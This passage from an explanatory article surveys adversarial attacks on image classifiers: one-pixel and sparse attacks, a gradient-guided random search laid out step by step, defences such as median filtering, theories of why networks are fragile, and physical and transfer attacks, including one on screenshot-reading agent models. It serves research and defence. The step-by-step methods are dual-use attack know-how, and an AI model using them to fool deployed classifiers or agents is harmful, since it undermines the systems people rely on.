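Most of the stronger attacks that followed can change several pixels, each to any colour. Sparse-RS, which Croce and colleagues published in 2022, needs only the classifier's scores, like the one-pixel attack. It keeps a single set of changed pixels, whereas the one-pixel attack keeps a population of 400 candidates. At each step, Sparse-RS swaps some of its pixels for others chosen at random and randomly sets each colour value of the new pixels to its minimum or maximum. It keeps the swap only if that lowers the attack's loss. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search continues.

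*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper from November 2026, uses a simple model to show why it helps so much to keep only the improvements. Suppose an image has $N$ pixels, of which $\gamma$ are helpful to the attacker. The attacker may change $k$ pixels, and the label flips once $r$ of them are helpful. If $j$ of the changed pixels are helpful so far, a random swap adds another when it removes one of the $k-j$ unhelpful pixels and brings in one of the $\gamma-j$ helpful ones that are still unused. There are $k(N-k)$ possible swaps of one pixel, so starting from no helpful pixels, the average number of steps is

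$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \frac{k(N-k)}{(k-j)(\gamma-j)}.$$

For example, if a CIFAR-10 image has $N = 1{,}024$, 50 helpful pixels, a budget of 20 and a label that flips at 10 helpful pixels, the search takes about 300 steps. The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps to find and the tenth about 45. An equally blind attack that keeps every swap, good or bad, would succeed at most once in about 70 million steps, because it must find ten helpful pixels at the same time.

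Attackers with access to the gradient can use sparse projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient to adjust both the choice of pixels and their colours, and accepts every step. But the gradient poorly predicts the effect of changes this large. The correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the prediction was useless or slightly misleading.

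Gradient and random searches fail on different networks, so the usual test has been sparse-AutoAttack, which combines them. It runs two versions of sparse projected gradient descent and then Sparse-RS, and combines their results as AutoAttack does.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches in a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search. Each step works like this:

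1. The attacker computes the gradient at the current altered image and uses it to rate every pixel.
2. The attacker draws some new pixels at random, with a preference for those that have high ratings, and draws some of the current pixels to drop, with a preference for those that seem to contribute least.
3. The attacker sets each new pixel to the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient indicate.
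4. The attacker runs the classifier on the result and keeps it only if it is closer to a wrong label.
5. The attacker doesn't propose the same pixel again until a change has succeeded.

The probability of drawing a pixel is proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which its rating exceeds the average. For new pixels, $T$ is 4, so a pixel rated two standard deviations above the average is only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For pixels to drop, where the ratings are often more reliable, $T$ is 1 and the factor is 7.4. The gradient was also a fairly good guide to colour, since on the nine CIFAR-10 networks its signs gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

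The table below shows how often each network still classified an image correctly after an attack of up to 10,000 steps or queries, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The gradient column gives the better of the two versions of sparse projected gradient descent.

| Network | Pixels changed | Gradient attack | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Gradient-guided Random Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
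| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 20 | 23.9% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

When attacks could change up to five pixels, or 0.5% of the image, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only about 6% of 2,000 test images correctly. With up to ten pixels changed, it got almost none right. On ImageNet, attacks changing up to 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture, reduced accuracy to about 3%. "Most natural images" is therefore a fair description of what five-pixel attacks can affect among clean images from the original CIFAR-10 test set. These experiments didn't test one-pixel attacks.

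Across 18 combinations of network and budget, Gradient-guided Random Search was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in eight and at most one percentage point weaker in nine. In the remaining case, the network's robust accuracy was 6.4% under Gradient-guided Random Search and 4.7% under sparse-AutoAttack. The new attack needs less than half as much computation per image as the full sparse-AutoAttack. Its most important component was the rule of keeping only changes that improve the attack. Without that rule, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points.

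The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of network. GreedyPixel, which changes pixels in an order fixed at the start, left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network 61.1% accurate with a budget of five pixels. A tester who used only GreedyPixel would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by a factor of ten. Gradient-guided Random Search needs the gradient, so it suits people testing their own model better than outside attackers and can't replace Sparse-RS for every purpose.

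### Defences against isolated pixels

A changed pixel of an extreme colour usually stands out from its neighbours, so smoothing is an obvious defence. A median filter replaces each value with the middle one of the nine values in the surrounding 3-by-3 square. Suppose those values are the whole numbers from 118 to 126, so the median is 122. If an attacker changes the 118 to 255, the median rises only to 123. Changing one pixel to any colour moves the median by at most one place in the order, but changing five pixels in the same square can set it to any value.

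A filter can also serve as a detector. The system classifies the image before and after smoothing, and raises an alarm if the two labels differ. Su and colleagues cite work in which such methods detected adversarial images with high accuracy, and they don't expect the one-pixel attack to evade these methods more easily than other attacks that change few pixels. They object that filtering and reclassifying takes time, which matters for a security camera or a car, and that nobody fully understands how filtering affects ordinary accuracy. They also note that attackers have evaded many published defences and detectors with small modifications to existing attacks.

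Researchers have measured the effect of adversarial training more thoroughly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares networks with different training under a budget of 20 pixels:

| CIFAR-10 network | Gradient attack | Sparse-RS | Gradient-guided Random Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks trained against small changes to every pixel (L∞) | 8.7% to 10.0% | 5.8% to 16.3% | 3.1% to 8.5% |
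| Four networks trained against L2 changes | 5.8% to 15.4% | 10.9% to 18.2% | 6.4% to 11.8% |
| ResNet-18 trained against sparse attacks | 75.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| ResNet-18 trained against sparse attacks, TRADES variant | 80.5% | 61.4% | 58.0% |

The ordinary ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0.1% with ten changed pixels, so its accuracy with twenty can't be higher. Training against L∞ or L2 changes raised accuracy by at most about 12 percentage points. This confirms that a good L∞ score is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who changes a few pixels completely. Training on sparse attacks that could change up to 120 pixels helped much more, raising accuracy to 34.8% or 58.0%, depending on the method.

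The gradient attack alone would have put those last two networks at 75.0% and 80.5%. For these networks, using the gradient to rank which pixels to add was worse than ranking them at random. Their designers had trained them against sparse projected gradient descent, and they learned to resist that attack better than changed pixels in general. Networks that resisted the single signed step but failed under repeated steps had the same weakness.

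### What researchers have tested, and on which networks

In October 2026, Morshed and colleagues published a review of 32 studies of one-pixel and similar attacks. They searched three databases and found 282 distinct records, of which 73 looked relevant. They couldn't obtain 25 of those, so a third of the potentially relevant papers are missing for reasons unrelated to their quality. They excluded another 16.

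The review finds that studies rely too much on toy benchmarks, cover few kinds of images and report their results inconsistently. Some newer attacks use maps of the most influential pixels to narrow the search. Others use program synthesis, in which software writes a program that carries out the attack. The defences fall into four groups: restoring suspicious pixels, detecting anomalies, transforming the input and training more robust models.

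Morshed and colleagues also write that changing a single pixel can "reliably" mislead a classifier, but in the original experiments the attack failed on about 70% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. When it succeeded, the classifier's average confidence in the wrong class was below 61%.

The largest gap in the evidence is on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. They have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, but Su and colleagues measured all their one-pixel success rates on convolutional networks. Morshed and colleagues list the specific weaknesses of transformers as a subject for future research.

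*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* provides some evidence from larger budgets. It tests XCiT-S12, a transformer with adversarial training against L∞ changes. On ImageNet with 50 changed pixels, XCiT-S12 kept an accuracy of 26.4%, while three convolutional networks that also had L∞ training kept 4.0% to 7.7%. The four networks differ in their training as well as their design, so the advantage may not come from the transformer design.

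*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) attacked an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B/16, by drawing thin coloured lines over about 1% of an ImageNet picture. The attack changed the label of 95.2% of 500 images within 5,000 rounds of queries, compared with 90.0% for the convolutional ResNet-50 and 100% for VGG16. But the lines cover about 500 pixels of a 224-by-224 picture and look like scratches, so the result gives little indication of how often a single pixel would fool the transformer.

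## Why small changes can alter the classification

The linear explanation of adversarial examples depends on thousands of tiny changes adding up, but a one-pixel attack changes only three of an image's 3,072 values. Because such attacks changed the labels assigned to many images, Su and colleagues argued that accumulation "might not be necessary" to explain why images are so sensitive.

### One pixel in the linear model

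The equal-weight classifier used earlier to explain the signed step gives a way to check this. All 3,072 of its weights are 0.01 or −0.01. A pixel has three colour values, and each can change by at most 1.0, so one pixel can shift the score by at most

$$3 \times 0.01 \times 1.0 = 0.03.$$

The signed step shifts the score by 0.96. Changing one pixel could lower a score of 0.5 only to 0.47, which reduces the probability of class A from 62.2% to 61.5%. One pixel could flip the label only if that probability was already below about 50.8%. At a score of 0.5, flipping the label would take changes to at least 17 pixels.

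This classifier is almost immune to the one-pixel attack, while real networks often aren't. They must differ from it in at least one of three ways: some pixels matter much more than others, the image already lies close to a decision boundary, or the pixel's effect grows non-linearly through the layers. Unequal weights alone would be enough. If the three weights at one pixel were 0.17, that pixel could shift the score by 0.5, and the signed step would still shift it by about 0.98. A classifier can therefore be vulnerable to both attacks. The one-pixel results show that accumulation over inputs isn't the only cause of errors, but they aren't evidence against accumulation as the explanation of attacks that change every value slightly.

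Su and colleagues found that a vulnerable image could often be made to take more than one wrong label, which suggests that it lies close to several boundaries. They also offer a reason why some label changes, such as ship to airplane, work mostly in one direction. If the region of images that a network labels "ship" is long and thin, ships lie near its edge, so a small change can easily move them out but seldom moves other images in. On the Kaggle images, the classes that showed this pattern differed between networks, so the cause probably lies in each trained network rather than in the pictures.

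### How one pixel's effect spreads

In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su followed the changed pixel through the layers of a ResNet, a deep convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each position. The part of the image that can affect one of these numbers is its receptive field. With 3-by-3 filters, a changed pixel can affect a 3-by-3 square in the first layer, a 5-by-5 square in the second, and a square 33 pixels wide after 16 layers, which is wider than a CIFAR-10 image. Any pixel can therefore influence an entire deep layer, but its influence varies in strength.

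To measure it, Vargas and Su ran the network on the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$ and subtracted the feature maps $F_{i,k}$ of each layer $i$. Their propagation map keeps the largest difference at each position:

$$PM_i = \max_k \big|F_{i,k}(x) - F_{i,k}(x')\big|.$$

In one successful attack, the difference began as a small spot, and by the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map. In places it was nearly as large as the highest value in the original maps. These measurements use the maximum over all filters, so they show only the most affected one. The average over all filters stayed at about the same strength from layer to layer, with most of the difference in a few feature maps.

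Some failed attacks spread as strongly as successful ones. In a picture of a horse, the change was still strong at the last layer and lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, but the label stayed the same. In a picture of an airplane, the change also spread strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. The average size of the difference was about the same for 318 successful attacks as for 682 failed ones. The failed changes tended to be farther from the centre of the image. A propagation map doesn't record whether a change raises or lowers a feature, so it can't show whether the pixel's effect pushes the class scores towards an error.

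*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* also tests how much the position matters. After each successful attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, Vargas and Su made the same change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels, and separately to a pixel anywhere in the image:

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the one-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
| Successful changes that also work on a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
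| Successful changes that also work on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

They conclude that the weak points are receptive fields rather than single pixels or neurons. Moving the change to a neighbouring pixel worked seven to ten times as often as changing a random pixel, which is clear evidence that sensitivity varies across the image. Still, about two thirds of the attacks failed after this move, so the exact position matters too. They take the similar rates on two very different networks as further support, though two networks are not many. They also suggest, but did not test, that the changed pixel disturbs which parts of the image count most towards the label.

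### Useful but fragile features

Most explanations concern adversarial examples in general. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks rely on "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the class but that a small change can reverse.

Suppose every cat photograph in a collection contained a faint chequerboard that made each pixel value 0.01 brighter or darker, and every dog photograph contained the opposite pattern. People wouldn't see it, but a network that added up the pattern could tell cats from dogs. An attacker could turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern by changing each value by 0.02, about five brightness steps. These small changes would add up across the image and alter the classification, because the network learned its weights from data in which the pattern distinguished cats from dogs.

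The main evidence comes from an experiment with deliberately wrong labels:

1. The researchers take a training image, such as a cat, and perturb it until an ordinary network labels it "dog".
2. They store the altered image with the label "dog". To a person it is simply a mislabelled cat.
3. They do this for the whole training set and train a new network on the result.
4. They test the new network on unaltered images with their true labels.

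The new network does much better than chance. The visible animals couldn't have taught it to recognise real dogs, so the perturbations must contain patterns that help. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the experiment in two versions. In one, the wrong labels are random, so the visible object gives no information about the label. In the other, every image of a class gets the same wrong label, such as "dog" for every cat, so a network that learns from the visible object will be wrong on every test image. Networks still learned some of the fragile patterns in the second version.

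The experiment shows only that some perturbations contain useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. One-pixel attacks look more like bugs, since a single yellow pixel hardly helps distinguish dogs from cats in photographs.

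### Many dimensions

Some theorists argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier with enough inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined a theorem of this kind. It applies to any class whose region takes up less than half of the cube of possible images. Let $P$ be the probability that the classifier either gets an image of that class wrong or can be fooled by a change of L2 size at most $\varepsilon$. Then

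$$P \ge 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest density of the class. If its images were spread evenly over the cube, $U$ would be 1, and a change of size 1 would be enough for at least 99.3% of them. That is less than the L2 size of turning one black pixel white. In a large image, a change of this size spread over all the values would be invisible.

Real images aren't spread out like this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that held all their images of a class. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the typical side of the box was about 0.45 long at 32 by 32 pixels and only 0.05 at 96 by 96. Even the larger box has a volume of about $10^{-1067}$, so $U$ is at least $10^{1067}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing for small changes. (The volumes are rough, because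 the researchers had only a few hundred original images per class for most of their data and added rotated, cropped and filtered copies.)

To measure what happens in practice, they then trained 192 networks on three collections of images, each network at a single resolution from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They recorded the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this change fell as resolution increased, by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for AI-generated images. For food photographs, the typical change per value fell from 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9.

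Whether the attack became easier depends on the measure. The largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the L2 size of the perturbation for food images rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry combined with the data, or the design of the networks. The effect was strongest when the task was to identify which AI system had generated an image. The researchers suggest this is because the clues in that task are weak, which would also fit the fragile-features explanation.

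Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the design alone can be enough. They consider convolutional networks with random weights, before any training, whose label is the sign of a single score. With high probability, three things hold for a given image:

- The score lies between $-a$ and $a$.
- The gradient of the score has a length of at least $C$.
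- Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

The gradient therefore has a length of at least $2C/3$ everywhere within that distance. An attacker who follows it for the full distance changes the score by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. They also show that a single gradient step of constant length works with a probability of at least 95%. Since $a$ and $C$ don't depend on the size of the image, the change per value shrinks as images grow. The mean squared change would fall 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels a side, more than Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found for their most robust trained networks.

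The proof covers networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers whose widths don't grow too much from layer to layer. It excludes the common rectified linear unit, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to extend to it. Training might remove the weakness. But a network with random weights hasn't learned any features from data, so adversarial examples can exist without features that are useful but fragile.

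### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. In the usual model, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can store 100 features if few of them occur at once. This is called superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 dimensions.

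Features interfere with each other when their directions aren't perpendicular. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $f_i$, it adds $a_i\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$ to the apparent strength of feature $j$. Suppose the direction for "dog" has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 50 others. A normal image might contain two of those features at strength 0.2, which adds only 0.04 to "dog". An attacker who switches on all 50 at that strength adds 1.0. Small contributions add up here as they do in the linear explanation, but over features inside the network instead of over pixels.

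Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied superposition by changing how often features occurred, because networks pack in more features when the features seldom occur together. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, apart from a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

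The evidence from a real network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis couldn't measure superposition in ResNet-18, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The approximations were more accurate for robust versions of the network, which suggests less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features. In the last stage, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, compared with 128 for images altered by a single signed step and 351 for images altered by projected gradient descent.

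No one has yet been able to reduce superposition directly in a real network and test whether that makes it more robust. Adversarial training doesn't settle the question, because it may change something else that causes both the robustness and the drop in superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes the network drop fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. The features it dropped had interfered more with others than the ones it kept. If this is right, less superposition could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause.

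### Categories much larger than people's

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the images a network puts in a class with the images people would put there. A network's perceptual manifold for "cat" is the set of all possible images to which it gives a cat probability above 90%. The researchers sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 90%.

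They estimated the dimension of each set from the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their main directions:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances give a dimension of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2. The dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. The paper's main comparison uses 20 for the photographs, based on a different method that puts the network's figure at 500 or more. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment". If the network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is probably close to it.

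In a simplified model with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid drops from about 500 to 50 as $d$ rises to 3,072. The remaining distance of about 7 is still four times the L2 size of the largest change possible when each colour value can shift by at most 8/255, so the model alone doesn't explain imperceptible attacks. In real networks, the measured squared distance approached zero for the highest dimensions. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional categories, but even the most robust had a dimension of about 250. Samples from most categories looked like noise, though a few from the most robust networks were recognisable, such as a deer from a category of dimension 80.

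The measurements of dimension and distance aren't independent, however. Random noise varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. If the search has to move only a short way from the noise, the samples will still look like noise and give a high dimension. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the sampling method. The 18 networks also don't show that lowering the dimension makes a network robust, because adversarial training could cause both the lower dimension and the robustness.

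Robust networks needn't categorise images as people do, either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, for example lion versus race car. Sixty people chose between the same two labels. Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, while a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

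The average of 50% follows from the design, since a person must agree with exactly one of two classifiers that disagree. One classifier could still have done much better than the others, but none did. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that hadn't been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust models didn't agree with people more often. These results are compatible with the claim of Salvatore and colleagues that full robustness requires human-like categories, but they mean that resistance to small changes is poor evidence that a network has such categories.

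### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these explanations concern different aspects of a network, and they could all be true of the same one. The fragile-features explanation is about what a network learns from its data, superposition is about how it stores what it has learned, and accumulation is about how small contributions add up to a wrong label. Larger images allow more of these contributions. Together, these effects could produce large, noise-filled categories.

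Researchers disagree about the main cause. Gorton and Lewis think it may be superposition, while Ilyas and colleagues trace the problem to fragile features in the data. The experiment with wrong labels doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because Gorton and Lewis also expect its result. They think the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. A decisive test would reduce superposition in a real network while leaving its features unchanged. The network should become much more robust if superposition is the main cause, but stay about as vulnerable if fragile features are, because an attacker could still reverse them. Salvatore and colleagues' hypothesis needs a similar test, in which training shrinks the network's categories without using adversarial examples. None of their 18 networks was trained this way.

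Researchers could repeat the wrong-label experiment for the one-pixel attack, using images that differ from the originals by one pixel. A network trained on these images should recognise unaltered images better than chance if the perturbations contain useful features, but not if they are bugs in one network's weights. The researchers would have to balance the pairs of original and wrong classes, because changing one pixel gets cats classified as dogs much more often than as automobiles, and a new network could learn something about dogs just from ordinary cat features labelled "dog".

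## What image attacks assume about access to the input

A classifier can be sensitive to a change that no attacker is able to make. In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers had the image as a file, changed it and passed the result straight to the classifier. Attacks of this kind rest on six assumptions:

1. The attacker holds the exact input that the classifier will judge. Another photograph of the same cat would usually need a new perturbation.
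2. The attacker can write any allowed value into that input, which for an image means any colour at any pixel. The attacker in the 2013 PDF experiment had less freedom and could add keywords but not remove them.
3. The model stays fixed while the attacker works. Differential evolution, for example, compares a new candidate's probability with one from an earlier generation. If the provider replaced the model in between, the two numbers would come from different classifiers.
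4. The attacker can compute the model's response to the altered input or obtain it with a query.
5. Trials are cheap, and nobody notices them.
6. One wrong answer on that input counts as success. This helps an attacker who can choose among several images. If an attack works on 30% of images, the chance that it works on at least one of ten unrelated images is 97%.

The four families of attack differ mainly in what they require of the model:

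| Assumption | White-box | Score-based | Label-only | Transferred from a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker holds the exact input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker can write any allowed value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model stays fixed | Yes, and matches the attacker's copy | Yes, during the whole search | Yes, during the whole search | Only roughly: it must keep making similar mistakes |
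| Attacker gets the response to that input | Computes it, with gradients | Probabilities | Labels | Not needed |
| Trials are cheap and unnoticed | Yes, on the attacker's own computer | Yes, often thousands of queries | Yes, often thousands of queries | Only for training the substitute, if at all |
| One wrong answer is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### One pixel, chosen from all of them

The one-pixel attack doesn't use gradients, but it does require direct access to the input. Its search tries positions across the whole image, so the attacker needs the complete image and the ability to change any pixel in it, even though the final version differs in only one. Su and colleagues made this point in 2018 when they defended their five-pixel attack, arguing that it needs no more access than the one-pixel attack.

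An attacker who controlled only one fixed pixel, such as a faulty point on a camera sensor, would be much weaker. When Vargas and Su moved successful one-pixel changes to a random position, only 3% to 5% still worked. Trying other colours at that position would help somewhat, but the attacker still could not choose among the 1,024 positions.

### Printed and photographed images

Kurakin and colleagues tested what happens when an altered image has to pass through a camera. They printed ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and used software to crop each picture and restore its original size. They then gave the results to Inception v3, the network for which they had computed the perturbations. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. These are the results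 for a budget of 16 brightness steps:

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of altered prints | Share of successful attacks that photographing undid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single signed step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Accuracy on photographs of the unaltered prints was 71% to 80%. The attack that was most effective on image files was the least effective after printing and photographing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler perturbations, which a printer and camera destroy more easily. Smaller perturbations also survived less often. When each pixel could change by at most two brightness levels, printing and photographing the images undid 61% to 82% of the successful attacks.

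They also tried pictures on which the attack had already produced a wrong label with at least 80% confidence. The single-step attack worked better on these, cutting accuracy on the photographs to 5.1%. With the basic iterative method, accuracy was 60.0%, higher than on random pictures, so a confident error on the digital file doesn't guarantee an error on the photograph.

Kurakin and colleagues could not control the exact pixel values the camera recorded, but they still controlled everything in the cropped picture. Someone trying to fool a security camera usually can't alter the whole scene. However, they did not adapt their perturbations to the camera, so a specialised attack could do better. Some of their prints also fooled a phone app that used a different model.

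A single-pixel change is harder to capture with a camera. If the camera's pixel grid is half a pixel out of line with the print in both directions, each of four pixels gets a quarter of the colour change. Morshed and colleagues describe a physical test on traffic signs in which the one-pixel approach succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles from 0 to 45 degrees.

### Resizing, compression and noise

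An attacker who uploads a file avoids the camera, but the service may process the image before classifying it. Suppose a website shrinks a photograph from 2,240 to 224 pixels a side by averaging blocks of 10 by 10. Turning one black pixel white in the upload then changes one pixel of the small image by at most 255/100, or 2.55 brightness steps. To turn a pixel of the small image white, the attacker has to know where the blocks lie and whiten all 100 pixels in one of them.

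JPEG compression divides an image into 8-by-8 blocks and describes each one as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest ones. A single changed pixel contributes to nearly all 64 patterns. If its brightness changes by 123 levels, the typical contribution is 123/8, or about 15. At a quality setting of 75, the usual rounding steps for brightness run from 5 to 61, and in an otherwise flat block any contribution smaller than half a step disappears. This leaves a fainter, blurrier spot. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) also identifies the loss of fine detail as the main reason compression weakens gradient attacks. According to *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), compression often reverses small signed-step perturbations but not large ones.

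Two papers from August 2026 found very different effects from compressing the attacked image. *MissClick* attacks models that take a screenshot and return the coordinates to click. JPEG compression at quality 75 or a light blur cut the attack's success rate from 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another, while ordinary accuracy fell by up to five percentage points. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* reports that light compression helped detectors of AI-generated pictures only slightly. Stronger compression made the detectors worse, and they still generally misclassified the altered fakes.

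For one-pixel changes, the closest measurement comes from Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt, in *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*. They attacked 1,000 images from the original CIFAR-10 test set on the same three network designs that Su and colleagues had used. They then applied either a 3-by-3 median filter or random noise with a standard deviation of about 13 brightness steps:

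| Network | Successful attacks, out of correctly classified images | Labels that the median filter restored | Labels that random noise restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 358 of 801 | 203 (57%) | 160 (45%) |
| Network in Network | 382 of 854 | 242 (63%) | 133 (35%) |
| VGG16 | 527 of 815 | 364 (69%) | 182 (35%) |

Arvidsson and colleagues trained their own networks and varied the scale factor in the search. Their attack succeeded on 45% to 65% of the correctly classified images, compared with the 23% to 35% that Su and colleagues found on the same test set, so one-pixel success rates appear to depend a good deal on such details.

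The median filter removed the visible pixel every time. Arvidsson and colleagues think that when the label was still wrong, the blurring had made the small picture hard to recognise. Adding noise left the changed pixel in place but still restored more than a third of the labels, so many of the errors must also have depended on the exact values of the other pixels.

In these tests of the median filter, noise and *MissClick*, the attacker had not planned for the processing. A score-based attacker who queries the real service accounts for it automatically, because the returned probabilities include the effects of resizing and compression, so the search favours pixels that survive them. A white-box attacker can add an approximation of the processing to the gradient calculation, as Athalye and colleagues did for rounding. Processing is therefore a bigger obstacle to attacks prepared elsewhere.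 Random camera noise is a bigger obstacle than compression, because compression treats the same file the same way every time.

### Attacks through a substitute model

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) tested whether attacks on a substitute model would also work on classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, using only the labels these services returned.

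In the MetaMind attack, researchers started with either 150 MNIST digits or 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They queried the service for labels and trained a substitute model on the labeled images. For each image, they then computed how the substitute's output for its label changed with each pixel, and created a new image by shifting pixels by 0.1 according to the sign of that change. They queried the labels of the new images and trained the substitute again. Each round doubled the collection, so 100 drawn digits became 6,400 images after six rounds. By contrast, a substitute trained on images of random noise learned nothing useful.

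The attacks worked even though the two substitutes were only 81% and 67% accurate. Signed steps with a budget of 0.3 made the MetaMind classifier misclassify 84.24% of the digits when computed with the first substitute and 78.72% with the second. Attacks using simple linear substitutes trained with 800 queries produced error rates of 96.19% on Amazon's classifier and 88.94% on Google's.

These numbers are weaker evidence about commercial services than they may seem. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training images themselves and used each company's software to train a digit classifier on them. Amazon's was a linear model, which is particularly easy to fool. A budget of 0.3 is also about 77 brightness steps. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) contrasts the Google service in this test, which customers use to train models on their own data,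 with Cloud Vision, a ready-made classifier that Google trained on large amounts of its own data.

A substitute can also get around a defence that hides gradients. The signed step failed against a network with defensive distillation when Papernot and colleagues computed it on that network, but worked when they computed it on an undistilled substitute. Adversarial training with large steps was a more effective defence. When they trained a network on signed steps of size 0.3, only 1.31% of attacks of that size from a substitute succeeded.

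Changes to a few pixels transfer less readily. Papernot and colleagues also used the saliency map attack, which changes selected pixels completely. When it changed 56 pixels of an MNIST image, or 7.14%, an average of 14.70% of the altered digits fooled the target, compared with 55.53% when it changed 224 pixels. Changing a single pixel would probably work even less often, though Morshed and colleagues list transfer between models among the persistent gaps in one-pixel research. Transfer can also be weak when an attack changes every pixel. In *MissClick*, targeted attacks limited to 16 brightness steps per pixel succeeded only 3.4% and 8.7% of the time when moved between two screen-reading models.

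### Query limits and detection

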